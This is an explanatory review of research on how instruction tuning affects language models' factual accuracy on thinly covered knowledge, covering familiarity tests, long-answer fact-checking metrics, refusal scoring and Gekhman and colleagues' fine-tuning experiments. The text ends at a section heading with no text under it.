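# How instruction tuning affects accuracy on knowledge that pre-training covered thinly

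## Pre-training, instruction tuning and thinly covered knowledge

Instruction tuning trains a language model that continues text to answer requests instead. Developers collect example requests with good answers and adjust the model to make those answers more probable. The answers usually contain many facts, some of which rarely appear in the pre-training text. Some researchers suspect that training on such answers makes the model respond more fully and confidently, but with a smaller share of true statements. They suspect that this also happens on kinds of request absent from the tuning data, and that it affects facts the model could state correctly before tuning.

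### How a base model picks up facts

A language model is a neural network with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. In pre-training, developers train the network on an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, to predict each token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it. After each batch of text, an optimisation procedure slightly adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the tokens that actually came next. The model learns facts through these updates. If the text contains the sentence "Dante was born in Florence", the update makes "Florence" a little more probable after "Dante was born in", and after enough such updates the model completes the sentence correctly. The resulting network, before any instruction tuning, is called the base model.

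Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, followed this process update by update. They took partly trained versions of OLMo, a model with public training data, and resumed pre-training while slipping in passages about invented entities, such as a government of Mars. Some passages appeared once. Others appeared ten times, 100 training steps apart, either word for word or in paraphrase. Each appearance made the log probability of the correct completion jump, and it then sank again as training moved on to other text. To track the loss they defined retainability, the fraction of the gain that survives *t* steps after the peak that follows the last exposure:

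$$R(t) = \frac{\ell(\text{peak}+t) - \ell(\text{before})}{\ell(\text{peak}) - \ell(\text{before})}$$

ℓ is the log probability of the correct completion, and "before" means before the model was first trained on the passage. R starts at 1 and reaches 0 when the gain is entirely lost. Forgetting follows a power law in the number of training steps.

A model's knowledge of a fact therefore builds up only if the next mention arrives before the gain from the last one has gone. Thousands of mentions constantly renew that knowledge, but if a fact has only five mentions scattered over trillions of tokens, the gain may fade almost completely between them. Chang and colleagues suggest this is why models know rare facts badly. They are extrapolating, since their experiments followed the invented facts for a small part of a full pre-training run, but their explanation fits what other groups have measured.

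The wording of a fact's mentions matters as well as their number. Verbatim repetition produced larger gains than paraphrasing, but the model also forgot the fact faster, so the two ended at a similar level. With paraphrases, however, the model learned to complete a reworded sentence almost as well as the original. Coverage therefore means both how often a fact appeared in the pre-training text and in how many forms it appeared.

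Some facts appear far more often in pre-training data than others. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, suggest as an illustration that one pass through Wikipedia might expose a model to the capital of the United States a thousand times, and one pass through Common Crawl, a vast scrape of the web, a million times. Developers cannot easily make up the difference for obscure facts. Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024), in *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction*, point out that developers typically run through the corpus roughly once, so a fact with three mentions gets about three exposures.

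Lu and Zhang (2026), in *What the Loss Curve Misses*, tested how many exposures a model needs to learn a fact. They mixed biographies of made-up people into ordinary web text, with each person appearing between 1 and 256 times. Their models rarely learned facts that appeared eight times or fewer, and recall rose mostly between about 10 and 100 exposures. The models were tiny, with about 40 million parameters and a billion tokens of training text, so the shape of the curve probably applies to large models better than the numbers do.

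### How closely accuracy follows frequency

The link between frequency and accuracy in real models was well established by 2023. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the pre-training documents that mention both the entity in a trivia question and its answer. The accuracy of BLOOM-176B, a large open model, rose from 25% to above 55% as the count went from 10 to 10,000. The count is noisy, since only a third of the 300 documents they checked by hand held enough information to answer the question. Greater difficulty does not seem to explain the lower accuracy on rare questions, because people given the relevant text did best on those questions. Kandpal and colleagues also deleted the relevant documents for a sample of questions and trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model afresh. Accuracy fell markedly on questions that had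 many relevant documents before the deletion, which is fairly direct evidence that the number of relevant documents affects accuracy.

*When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen et al., 2022) used the monthly Wikipedia page views of the entity in each question as a stand-in for frequency, which is harder to measure. Larger models improved mostly on questions about popular entities. On the 4,000 least popular of the 14,000 questions, a 20-billion-parameter model scored 16% and the much larger GPT-3 scored 19%.

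That last finding is dated, but the underlying relation still holds. For a later OLMo checkpoint, *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.93 between the logarithm of a fact's frequency and the probability that the model recalls it. According to *LMEnt* (2025), when a fact first appears in training and how the text refers to the entity may also affect whether the model learns the fact or later loses it.

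*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) is the most informative study of recent commercial models. It used 2,150 facts from Wikipedia to measure storage and recall separately. A model counts as having stored a fact if it can produce it when given the passage that originally preceded it. It counts as directly recalling the fact if it can answer plain questions about it, in different wordings and in both directions, without reasoning first. Gemini-3-Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most viewed pages and 94.5% of those from the least viewed. Of the facts it had stored, it directly recalled 84.6% of the popular ones and 63.3% of the rare ones. Overall, it had stored and could directly recall about 84% of popular facts and 60% of rare ones, and missing storage accounts for very little of that gap. Letting the model reason before answering narrowed the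 gap but did not close it.

So in a strong model, a thinly covered fact is often stored but hard to recall. However, Wikipedia facts are fairly prominent, and a detail from a specialist journal may well be missing. Gemini-3-Pro has also been tuned, so we cannot tell from the figures how much of the recall problem already existed in the base model. Calderon and colleagues mention that later training may introduce new knowledge that undermines the use of the old.

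Thin coverage can lead a model to say less about a subject without making its statements much less accurate. When *Beyond Questions* (2026) compared obscure entities with popular ones, GPT-5.4's recall, roughly the share of the available facts it stated, rose from 0.242 for the most obscure group to 0.387 for the most popular. Its precision, the share of its statements that were correct, rose only from 0.757 to 0.792. DeepSeek V3.2's precision fell more clearly, from 0.630 for popular entities to 0.512 for obscure ones. In *The Chronicles of RiDiC* (2026), long answers from Llama and Qwen models scored about twice as well on frequent entities as on rare ones. Models differ in how they handle subjects they know little about, and training after the base model is an obvious possible reason.

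### What instruction tuning adds

A base model given a question may answer it or continue with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. Instruction tuning corrects this by supervised fine-tuning on pairs of instructions and target answers. The training is still next-token prediction, and it raises the probability of every token in the target answer, given the instruction. Developers rely on the result carrying over to kinds of request that are not in the tuning data, since no set of examples could cover everything users ask.

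In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) made the best-known argument that a small collection is enough. They tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA base model on 1,000 examples: 400 answers from the Stack Exchange forums, 200 wikiHow articles, 150 pieces of creative writing from Reddit, 50 items from an existing collection of language tasks and 200 answers they wrote themselves. Human judges rated the model's responses as good as or better than those of GPT-4, then the leading model, in 43% of comparisons. With a smaller model, enlarging the training set up to sixteenfold did not improve the graded quality of the responses.

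Zhou and colleagues took this as strong support for their Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, or more descriptively, the style-and-format hypothesis. It holds that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge and capabilities in pre-training, and that tuning teaches it which formats to use with users. On this view, a tuned model can handle unseen tasks because it already had the abilities, and the examples only showed it how to use them.

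The direct evidence on unseen tasks was limited. On 20 prompts with no related training example, the team rated 45% of responses excellent and 20% failures, compared with 50% and 12% on their main sample of 50 prompts. More importantly, the ratings measured whether a response met the request and which response people preferred. Nobody checked the answers claim by claim, so the results don't show whether the model had become more or less truthful.

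The hypothesis is still in dispute. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) notes that supporters of the hypothesis cite different kinds of evidence: that tuning works with few examples, that it works with changes to few parameters, or that a good prompt can replace it. The paper also objects that "knowledge" and "format" have never had precise definitions in this debate. This matters for factual accuracy because a format can require facts.

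### A citation the model may never have stored

One of LIMA's training answers, about the movement of brain cells, cites "(Klämbt, 2009)" to support the point that glial cells (the cells that support neurons) migrate. The answer contains nothing false, and the reference is genuine. It evidently points to a review article, *Modes and regulation of glial migration in vertebrates and invertebrates*, which describes a pronounced ability to migrate as a hallmark of all glial cells.

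Wu, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Truthfulness and Informativeness with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning*, give this citation as an example of knowledge that is probably too niche for a model to have learned in pre-training. This is their judgement, not a measurement, and a larger model might well have learned it. Tuning raises the probability of "Klämbt" and "2009" at that point in the answer, just as it does for the ordinary words around them. If the base model already associates the finding with the name, the example trains it to state that association. If not, the model can fit the example by memorising the pairing, or by becoming more likely to put some plausible surname and year after a claim about biology. A model that has learned only to add a surname and year may invent a plausible citation when asked about another tissue.

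Citing sources is a matter of style, and a model can learn the format of a well-informed answer on subjects where it lacks the information. Instruction tuning could therefore make answers less accurate even if the style-and-format hypothesis is correct. Wu and colleagues describe a general trade-off in which instruction tuning makes answers more informative but may make them less truthful, especially on unseen tasks.

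### Two failures under one name

The claim covers two distinct failures. In one, the model makes up an answer that it never learned. In the other, which may be called factual forgetting, it wrongly answers a question that it answered correctly before fine-tuning.

*Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) includes two questions that show the difference between errors the base model already made and errors that tuning introduced. Before any fine-tuning, the base model consistently and correctly named Ernest Holmes as the founder of Science of Mind. When asked where Benedict is located, it answered Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington and Texas, but never Hubbard County, the correct answer. If a tuned version answers "Louisiana", it is making up an answer, as the base model already did. But if it gets the founder wrong, something in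 the tuning has made it lose an answer it used to give.

The remedies differ too. Answering "I don't know" is an improvement in Benedict's case, but in Ernest Holmes's case it avoids a false statement and still loses a correct answer. A single accuracy score can fail to distinguish these outcomes.

The distinction is not always sharp, since Calderon and colleagues found that a model can hold a fact and produce it only under favourable conditions. An error on a familiar fact is also not always a sign of damage from tuning. In one sample conversation from LIMA, the model names Neil Armstrong as the first person to step onto the Moon, then a few turns later writes a fictional essay in which Buzz Aldrin steps out before him. Tuning may have caused the inconsistency, or it may have been chance in how the model sampled its words. Only a comparison with the base model over many questions could distinguish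 the two.

Researchers use "hallucination" for two kinds of failure. Gekhman and colleagues mainly mean errors on knowledge the model already had, while Wu and colleagues mean confident detail that goes beyond what the model stored. More broadly, the word covers any plausible but false statement.

Four accounts compete to explain the effect, though more than one could be true at once:

- The behaviour account, a conjecture that Gekhman and colleagues credit to Leo Gao, John Schulman and Yoav Goldberg among others, is that tuning on unfamiliar facts teaches a model to answer whether or not it knows.
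- The suppression account, due to Ghosal and colleagues, is that tuning on weakly stored facts makes a model attend less to the entity in the question and fall back on a generic answer, such as "actor" when the question is about someone's occupation.
- The interference account is that learning new facts disturbs similar facts already in the model's parameters.
- The incentives account puts most of the errors down to gaps left by pre-training and to scoring rules that reward a guess over an admission of ignorance.

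## How familiarity and factual accuracy are measured

Choosing between these accounts requires measuring which facts the base model had already learned and how often the tuned model's statements are true. Researchers can't read a model's knowledge directly from its parameters, so every test of familiarity relies on indirect evidence, and the tests in use would classify some facts differently.

### Asking the base model many times

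Gekhman and colleagues start from the idea that a model knows the answer to a question if it gives that answer when asked. To get a base model to answer, they use a 4-shot prompt, which puts four solved examples of the same kind before the question. For example, to test whether the model knows Ron Konopka's occupation, they list four other people with their occupations (such as Nicolas Roeg, film director) and leave Konopka's blank.

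The choice of examples can change the answer, and so can chance, because a model only assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens and software then picks one. The team's test, SliCK (short for Sampling-based Categorization of Knowledge), therefore asks each question many times:

1. Draw ten random sets of four examples, which gives ten prompts.
2. For each prompt, take one greedy answer, in which the software always picks the most probable next token.
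3. For each prompt, also sample 16 answers at a temperature of 0.5, a setting that sometimes lets less probable tokens through.
4. Compare all 170 answers with the reference answer, and work out the share of correct answers among the 10 greedy ones and among the 160 sampled ones.

These two shares put the question into one of four categories. The last column gives the proportion of EntityQuestions, a set of questions made from Wikidata facts, that falls into each category when the base model is Google's PaLM 2-S.

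| Category | Rule | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Every greedy answer is correct | Who founded Science of Mind? Always Ernest Holmes | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | Some greedy answers are correct | What is the capital of Toledo District? Belmopan with some prompts, Punta Gorda (correct) with others | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | No greedy answer is correct, but some sampled ones are | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? Greedy answers include film director and actor; sampled ones include musician and journalist (correct) | 17% |
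| Unknown | No answer is correct | Where is Benedict located? Never Hubbard County | 36% |

Everything outside the Unknown category counts as known, so one correct answer in 170 is enough. Gekhman and colleagues argue that even an occasional correct answer shows some association with the fact. This threshold seems generous for questions with few possible answers. Only 364 of the 7,890 training questions about which country something is in were Unknown, compared with 4,170 of the 7,921 about where someone was born. The model has probably learned more about countries, but with 160 samples it could also produce the right country by chance.

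The Unknown label looks reliable, because fine-tuned models correctly answered at most 3.2% of the test questions that carried it. Gekhman and colleagues compared SliCK with a method that needs less computation, which shows the model the reference answer and uses the probability the model gives to "True" as a measure of knowledge. When both methods labelled the same share of questions as unknown, a fine-tuned model correctly answered more of the other method's "unknown" questions than of SliCK's. Fine-tuned models also answered more of SliCK's "unknown" questions correctly when it used fewer than ten prompts. Sorting the dataset took more than 15 million model runs, and the team tested only one base model.

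They could have avoided the problem by training on invented facts, which no model could have learned beforehand. They decided against it because a false fact about a real person may contradict something the model has already learned, making it a correction rather than a new fact. Facts about invented people avoid this, but in practice most new facts concern people and places already in the model's training data.

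### Popularity and graded scores

Familiarity can also be estimated without querying the model, by assuming that it knows more about popular entities. The page views and document counts described earlier rely on this assumption. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) sorted people by how often they appear in pre-training text, and found that the share of ChatGPT's statements that were supported fell from 80% to 16% as the people became rarer. In *WildHallucinations*, Zhao, Goyal and colleagues (2024) used a cruder division, between entities with and without a Wikipedia page.

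Popularity, though, describes an entity rather than each fact about it. A model may have seen a person's name thousands of times in training without ever seeing their birthplace. Popularity also ranks entities the same way for every model, regardless of size, so it cannot show which facts a particular model lacks. It works best for comparing large groups of facts.

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, also query the base model but give each question a graded unfamiliarity score instead of a category. For TriviaQA, they prompt the model with a few solved examples and sample 12 answers, and the score is the number of wrong ones. For MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, the score is the negative log likelihood of the correct letter, −ln *p*. If the model gives the correct letter a probability of 0.9, the score is 0.11. If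 it gives all four letters equal probability, the score is 1.39, and lower probabilities for the correct letter give higher scores. They call a training example unfamiliar when its score exceeds a chosen threshold.

Researchers can use the graded score to plot how a tuned model's behaviour changes as questions become less familiar. The multiple-choice and open-ended versions test somewhat different things, because a model may be able to pick the right answer from four options but unable to produce it without seeing them.

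### Scoring single claims in a long answer

These methods suit short questions, but the answers in instruction-tuning data are often long. Wu and colleagues counted an average of 44 atomic claims (single checkable statements) per LIMA answer, and the model may be familiar with only some of them. They score each claim separately with claim-conditioned probability (CCP), which Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues designed to flag doubtful statements in a model's own output (*Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification*, 2024).

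A word can have low probability for reasons other than uncertainty about the fact. Partway through a biography, a model's probability might be split between giving the person's field of study and giving their graduation year, or between the words "art" and "painting". Neither split suggests a factual error. If the probability is split among "painting", "acting" and "sculpture", the model is probably uncertain about what the person studied. CCP is meant to measure only this uncertainty about the content of the claim.

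To do so, it takes the ten most probable words at each position in the claim and swaps each one in. A smaller model, trained to judge whether one text follows from another, compares the result with the original. If the new version entails the original, the two have the same meaning. If it contradicts the original, it is a claim of the same type with different content. If it does neither, the word belongs to some other type of claim, and the calculation leaves it out. The score for the word $x_j$ is then

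$$\text{CCP}(x_j)=\frac{\sum_{k\,\in\,\text{same meaning}}P(x_j^k\mid x_{<j})}{\sum_{k\,\in\,\text{same claim type}}P(x_j^k\mid x_{<j})}$$

where $x_j^k$ is the *k*-th alternative and $x_{<j}$ is the text before it. The denominator covers both the entailing and the contradicting alternatives. The fraction is a conditional probability: given that the model makes this type of claim here, how likely is it to make this particular one? Function words such as "the" automatically score 1. The uncertainty of the whole claim *C* is

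$$U(C)=1-\prod_{j\in C}\text{CCP}(x_j)$$

Suppose a claim has two words that matter. For the first, alternatives with the same meaning have a total probability of 0.6, and alternatives that make any claim of that type total 0.8, so the score is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. For the second, the totals are 0.5 and 0.6, so the score is 0.83. The product of the two scores is 0.625, so the claim's uncertainty is 0.375. Multiplying the raw probabilities instead would give at most 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, and an uncertainty of at least 0.7. Much of that would be uncertainty about what the model will mention next.

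Fadeeva and colleagues tested CCP by measuring how often it gives a randomly chosen unsupported claim a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen supported one. Guessing would score 50%. On English biographies written by four models, CCP scored between 58% and 71%. This was better than simpler probability measures, but CCP would still misjudge many individual claims.

Wu and colleagues apply CCP to answers that people wrote, which is a new use for it, and treat the most uncertain quarter of the claims in a dataset as unfamiliar. "Unfamiliar" therefore means less familiar than most of the same dataset, and a quarter of the claims count as unfamiliar however much the model knows. The uncertainty cut-off is higher in LFRQA, a collection of about 14,000 long answers written by people, than in LIMA, so a claim that counts as unfamiliar in LIMA could count as familiar in LFRQA.

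CCP doesn't work on some kinds of text. In an example from Wu and colleagues, a model has to work out *a* = 2 + 2 and then *b* = *a* + 1. If it wrongly writes *a* = 3, it may then write *b* = 4 with complete confidence, because that follows from *a* = 3. CCP would flag the first step and pass the second, although both are wrong. In creative writing, uncertainty about the next word has little to do with facts. CCP also can't check claims inside a table, such as the populations of German cities listed in one LIMA answer. Wu and colleagues therefore use it only on requests for information, which make up 171 of LIMA's 1,022 examples.

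### Testing whether the model can recall a claim

Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, object that token probabilities depend on how a claim is worded and where it stands in the answer. They add that an answer can require knowledge it never states. To write a haiku, for instance, a model has to know that the form has three lines. So they list such background knowledge among the claims, and test the base model on every claim that depends on factual knowledge:

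1. GPT-5-mini, a stronger model, writes five differently worded questions about the claim, each of which makes sense without the original answer.
2. The base model answers each question twice, at a temperature of 0.5.
3. GPT-5-mini judges whether each of the ten answers entails the claim, contradicts it or is unrelated to it.
4. The claim counts as familiar if at least two of the five questions receive an entailing answer and no more than two receive a contradicting one.

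The team requires two entailing questions because the wording of a single question may reveal the answer. It allows some contradictions because a vague question can have several right answers.

The test can pick out one unfamiliar detail in an otherwise familiar answer. One training answer includes the true claim that dark matter makes up about 85% of the matter in the universe. Qwen3-4B, the base model, answered 27% all ten times, which is dark matter's share of all mass and energy. The test correctly labelled the claim unfamiliar, since the model could not recall it.

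The test also misclassifies some claims, mostly because of how GPT-5-mini words the questions. Another answer states that Warsaw became the capital of the Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth in 1596. The base model gave the right year in nine of its ten answers, but all five questions also asked for the city, and it named the wrong one for three of them. The claim failed, while an almost identical claim passed because its questions mentioned Kraków as the previous capital. Some of the claims classed as unfamiliar were probably familiar, since 19% of the 8,199 claims that failed never received a contradicting answer, and 5% were entailed by at least six of their ten answers.

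An invented case shows how much the choice of test matters. Suppose a base model answers a question correctly one time in ten, however the question is worded, and wrongly otherwise. SliCK would almost certainly label the fact as known, because at least one of its 160 samples would be correct. Kang and colleagues' unfamiliarity score would be about 11 out of 12. The recall test would almost always classify the fact as unfamiliar, because nearly every question would get a contradicting answer. An experiment on "unfamiliar" facts may therefore use facts that another team would have called weakly known.

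### Checking short answers

Accuracy is easiest to measure on closed-book questions, which a model has to answer from its parameters alone. Gekhman and colleagues score these by exact match, counting an answer as correct only if it is the same as the reference answer. A match reliably shows that an answer is correct, but correct answers that are worded differently are marked wrong. When they checked 100 answers that didn't match by hand, 90 were wrong, 6 were paraphrases of the right answer and 4 were more or less specific than the reference.

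Exact match is especially useful with SliCK, because together they can separate factual forgetting from invented answers. Gekhman and colleagues also excluded from the test set every person, place or other entity that appears in the training questions or answers, so the training data cannot supply the test answers. Differences in test accuracy between two versions of the model therefore come mostly from questions the base model could answer.

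Even this does not show whether the tuned model has lost the fact or still stores it but fails to produce it. Plain exact match also scores "I don't know" the same as a false answer.

### Checking long answers

For long answers, most studies use FActScore, which Min and colleagues introduced. They asked models for biographies of 183 people and split each response into atomic claims. Annotators then checked every claim against Wikipedia. For a response *y* with a set of claims $A_y$, the score is the share that the source supports:

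$$f(y)=\frac{\text{number of supported claims in }A_y}{|A_y|}$$

A model's FActScore is the average of *f*(*y*) over the prompts it answered. ChatGPT scored 58.3% in 2023. FActScore measures factual precision and gives no credit for completeness, so a model that writes two safe sentences can score higher than one that writes a full and mostly accurate page.

Response length also affects precision. Min and colleagues found that precision drops towards the end of a response, probably in part because writers and models mention the best-known facts first. If instruction tuning makes answers longer, precision can fall even though the model's knowledge is unchanged, so a lower FActScore alone does not show that tuning has damaged anything.

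A claim can also be unsupported without being false. PerplexityAI, a search-based system, listed *Cleopatra* among the films of the actress Julia Faye. Annotators marked the claim as unsupported because her Wikipedia page doesn't mention the film and the film's page doesn't mention her. Becker and colleagues leave out claims that the evidence neither confirms nor refutes, so their FActScores are not directly comparable with the original ones.

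Most later studies have a language model do the checking. Min and colleagues' automatic version produced scores for whole models that were within 2 percentage points of the human scores. It is much less reliable on single claims, where Fadeeva and colleagues found that it agreed with human annotators on only 77 of 100. Errors in both directions partly cancel out in an average, so the method is better for comparing models than for deciding whether a given sentence is true.

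Biographies of people with Wikipedia pages are a narrow test. WildHallucinations (WildHalu) covers 7,919 entities that users brought up in real conversations with chatbots. About half of them have no Wikipedia page, so the checker looks for evidence on the web instead. Wu and colleagues and Becker and colleagues both use 500 of these entities along with 500 biographies. Wu and colleagues chose the two tests because neither kind of prompt occurs in their training data. Both tests ask for a description of one named entity, so results might differ for other questions, such as how to treat a burn or why a currency collapsed.

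The measures above don't cover how useful an answer is, which Wu and colleagues judge separately as informativeness. They give GPT-4o two answers to the same prompt, one from a model tuned on LIMA, and ask which is more helpful, relevant, deep and detailed. They tell it to ignore correctness and length, so invented detail counts as much as real detail. They run each comparison in both orders because language-model judges tend to favour one position. The score is the percentage of wins plus half the percentage of ties, so 50 means level with the LIMA model. Becker and colleagues instead count supported claims, which comes closer to measuring how much true information the user receives.

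### Refusals and how to count them

How a study counts a model's refusals to answer can change its conclusions. Min and colleagues leave refusals out of the average FActScore. Becker and colleagues also call their metric FActScore, but they count a refusal as a fully supported response.

Suppose a model answers all 100 prompts in a test and 40% of the claims in each response are supported, so it scores 40. A second model refuses 50 of the prompts and has the same 40% precision on the rest. If each refusal counts as 100%, the second model scores (50 × 100 + 50 × 40)/100 = 70. It looks far more accurate, although its claims are no more reliable and it gives users half as many supported ones.

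Leaving refusals out gives both models 40, which is fairer here but not always. Suppose the first model's 40 is the average of 60% precision on 50 famous people and 20% on 50 obscure ones. A model with the same knowledge that refuses to answer about the obscure people would score 60 under Min and colleagues' rule, which leaves refusals out, and 80 if refusals counted as correct. The rise from 40 to 60 reflects a real improvement for users, who see fewer false statements, but the model is no better at stating facts.

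This problem occurred with one of Becker and colleagues' models, which refused to write 252 of 500 biographies and scored 76.4. Excluding the refusals, its average would be about 52. They acknowledge that the higher score partly reflects caution, and they report the numbers of refusals and supported claims alongside it.

UnknownBench, introduced in *Examining LLMs' Uncertainty Expression Towards Questions Outside Parametric Knowledge* (2023), tests whether models correctly refuse questions that lie beyond what they know. It pairs answerable questions with three kinds of unanswerable ones: questions with a false premise, questions about concepts with made-up names, and ordinary questions in which a made-up concept replaces a noun. Refusals are scored on precision (the share of refusals that fall on unanswerable questions) and recall (the share of unanswerable questions that the model refuses).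 If a model refuses 60 of 100 unanswerable questions and 20 of 100 answerable ones, its precision is 75% and its recall 60%. The benchmark gives only indirect evidence about knowledge that pre-training covered thinly, because a model could learn to spot made-up words and still invent an answer about a real but obscure village.

For current models, the most useful figures come from AA-Omniscience, which scores wrong answers and refusals separately. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, wrote 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, science and the humanities. The benchmark has three main scores:

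- Accuracy is the percentage of all questions that the model answers correctly.
- The net score runs from −100 to 100. Correct answers raise it, wrong answers lower it and refusals leave it unchanged.
- The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all responses that are not correct, including partial answers and refusals.

On 100 short questions, a model with 40 right and 60 wrong answers would have an accuracy of 40%, a net score of −20 and a hallucination rate of 100%. A model that refused half the questions and got 20 right and 30 wrong would have an accuracy of 20%, a net score of −10 and a hallucination rate of 37.5%. In this example, refusing improves the net score and hallucination rate but lowers accuracy.

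When AA-Omniscience appeared in November 2025, only four of 40 models had a positive net score, and the best scored 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. In the current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 67. The improvement is larger than the difference between these scores, because the new version leaves out questions that had become too easy.

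Fable 5.2 also has the highest accuracy, 79%. If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, about 12% of its answers were wrong and 9% were partial answers or refusals. So when it did not answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer more than half the time. Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model by current standards, has the third-lowest, at 8%. A low hallucination rate evidently does not require much knowledge, and a model that refused every question would have a rate of 0%.

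These scores come from models that have completed every stage of training, so they measure how often a model gives confident answers without the knowledge to support them, but not whether instruction tuning caused this. To test for that, researchers have to compare the same model before and after tuning, and change only the facts in the training answers.

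## What happens when the training answers contain unfamiliar facts

Gekhman and colleagues made this comparison in the experiment that later studies build on or dispute. They fine-tuned one base model, PaLM 2-S, many times on short factual questions and answers, varying between runs the share of facts they had labelled Unknown using SliCK, their test of repeated questioning. This is a simplified form of instruction tuning, since the only instruction in the training data was to answer the question. The simpler design meant that every example carried exactly one fact and the team could score answers by exact match.

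### Adding unknown facts

Every training set held 6,142 examples covering the same 12 kinds of question, such as where someone was born, which record label represents a musician or what the capital of a district is. Training ran for 50 epochs, or full passes through the training data, and the team measured accuracy on a separate set of questions after each one. Accuracy peaked after 5 to 10 epochs, and stopping at that peak is called early stopping. By the fiftieth epoch, the model reproduced every answer in its training set.

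Accuracy on the test questions fell as the share of Unknown examples rose, however long training lasted. The Unknown examples may have done harm, or the model may just have had less useful material, since every set was the same size and more Unknown examples meant fewer Known ones. To find out which, the team deleted the Unknown examples from each set and trained the model again on the rest. A set that was one-quarter Unknown, for example, shrank to about 4,600 examples.

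With early stopping, removing the Unknown examples made almost no difference to accuracy. After 50 epochs, models trained on the full sets were less accurate than models trained on the reduced ones, and the gap widened as the share of Unknown examples grew.

The delay occurs because the model learned Known examples faster than Unknown ones. At the early stopping point, it answered most of the Known training questions correctly but few of the Unknown ones, and its test accuracy declined as it learned the rest. The learning rate sets the size of each update, and the pattern held when the team raised or lowered it by a factor of ten.

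### Which answers the model lost

Gekhman and colleagues also built training sets that each used a single SliCK category, and a "natural" set that kept the categories in their original proportions. The table gives the percentage of test questions each resulting model answered correctly.

| Training examples | All questions, early stopping | All questions, 50 epochs | HighlyKnown, early stopping | HighlyKnown, 50 epochs | MaybeKnown, early stopping | MaybeKnown, 50 epochs |
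|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 40.5 | 40.0 | 98.7 | 98.4 | 60.1 | 58.8 |
| MaybeKnown | 43.6 | 43.2 | 98.4 | 97.5 | 69.9 | 68.2 |
| WeaklyKnown | 39.2 | 35.4 | 95.0 | 73.5 | 59.2 | 55.8 |
| Unknown | 37.5 | 25.8 | 95.6 | 55.8 | 52.9 | 36.6 |
| Natural mix | 43.5 | 41.8 | 98.0 | 95.5 | 67.6 | 61.7 |

The HighlyKnown columns effectively compare the fine-tuned model with the base model, whose greedy answers to these questions were always correct. The model trained on Unknown examples got about 110 of the 2,464 questions wrong at early stopping and roughly 1,090 (44%) wrong after 50 epochs. The lost answers concerned people and places that the training data never mentioned. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) attributes such factual forgetting mainly to interference between similar facts.

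The model trained on Unknown examples improved slightly on the hardest questions. Between early stopping and the fiftieth epoch, its accuracy rose from 6.5% to 12.2% on WeaklyKnown questions and from 0.6% to 3.2% on Unknown ones. It gained about 200 correct answers on these questions but lost about 1,420 on the HighlyKnown and MaybeKnown questions.

The harm seems to grow gradually as the training facts become less familiar. Fifty epochs on MaybeKnown examples lowered overall accuracy by only 0.4 points, which Gekhman and colleagues did not find statistically significant, so long training alone did not cause the harm. Even partly familiar facts were harmful. WeaklyKnown examples, which the base model could occasionally answer, cut accuracy on HighlyKnown questions from 95.0% to 73.5%.

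### Kinds of question absent from training

The team also tested the models on seven kinds of question that the training data did not contain: who owns, wrote, created, performed, founded or manufactured something, and what language it was written in. They excluded five other kinds as too close to the training questions. For example, they left out places of death because the training data covered places of birth.

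The same pattern appeared, more weakly, on kinds of question that were not in the training data. Accuracy fell by up to 6 points, compared with up to 14 on the kinds that were. Learning where one obscure place is located can therefore make a model worse at naming the founder of an unrelated company. Gekhman and colleagues think the model is learning to give answers that its knowledge does not support, which is the behaviour account. But more general damage to stored facts could also lower accuracy on unrelated questions, so this result alone doesn't settle the cause.

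These were new relations between entities, but the task stayed the same. Every test question was a single line with a short answer, from the same dataset as the training questions. A request for a biography is much further from the training data.

### Estimating the damage

Gekhman and colleagues summarised the main experiment with a linear regression. They count a training example as fitted once the model gives the right answer to it. After each epoch of each run, they recorded the test accuracy and the numbers of Known and Unknown examples fitted so far, $N_{\text{kn}}$ and $N_{\text{unk}}$. With |*D*| as the size of the training set, the best fit was

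$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{kn}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unk}}}{|D|}$$

Suppose half of the training set is Known. If the model has fitted all the Known examples and a tenth of the Unknown ones, the fractions are 0.5 and 0.05, and the formula predicts an accuracy of 36.9 + 3.65 − 0.415, or about 40.1%. If it then fits the remaining Unknown examples, both fractions are 0.5 and the predicted accuracy is 36.9 + 3.65 − 4.15 = 36.4%, nearly 4 points lower.

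When the team trained on such a half-and-half set, accuracy was 43.0% at early stopping and 38.8% after 50 epochs. The formula predicts a fall of 3.7 points, close to the measured 4.2, but puts both accuracies 2 or 3 points too low. It explains 86% of the variation across runs and epochs. For the seven new kinds of question, the coefficients were 36.2, +3.2 and −3.0, so both the benefit and the harm were less than half as large.

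A regression like this can't separate the effect of learning Unknown facts from the other effects of longer training, because a model that has fitted more Unknown facts has usually also trained for longer. The deletion experiment is better evidence that the Unknown examples caused the decline.

### The value of partly known facts

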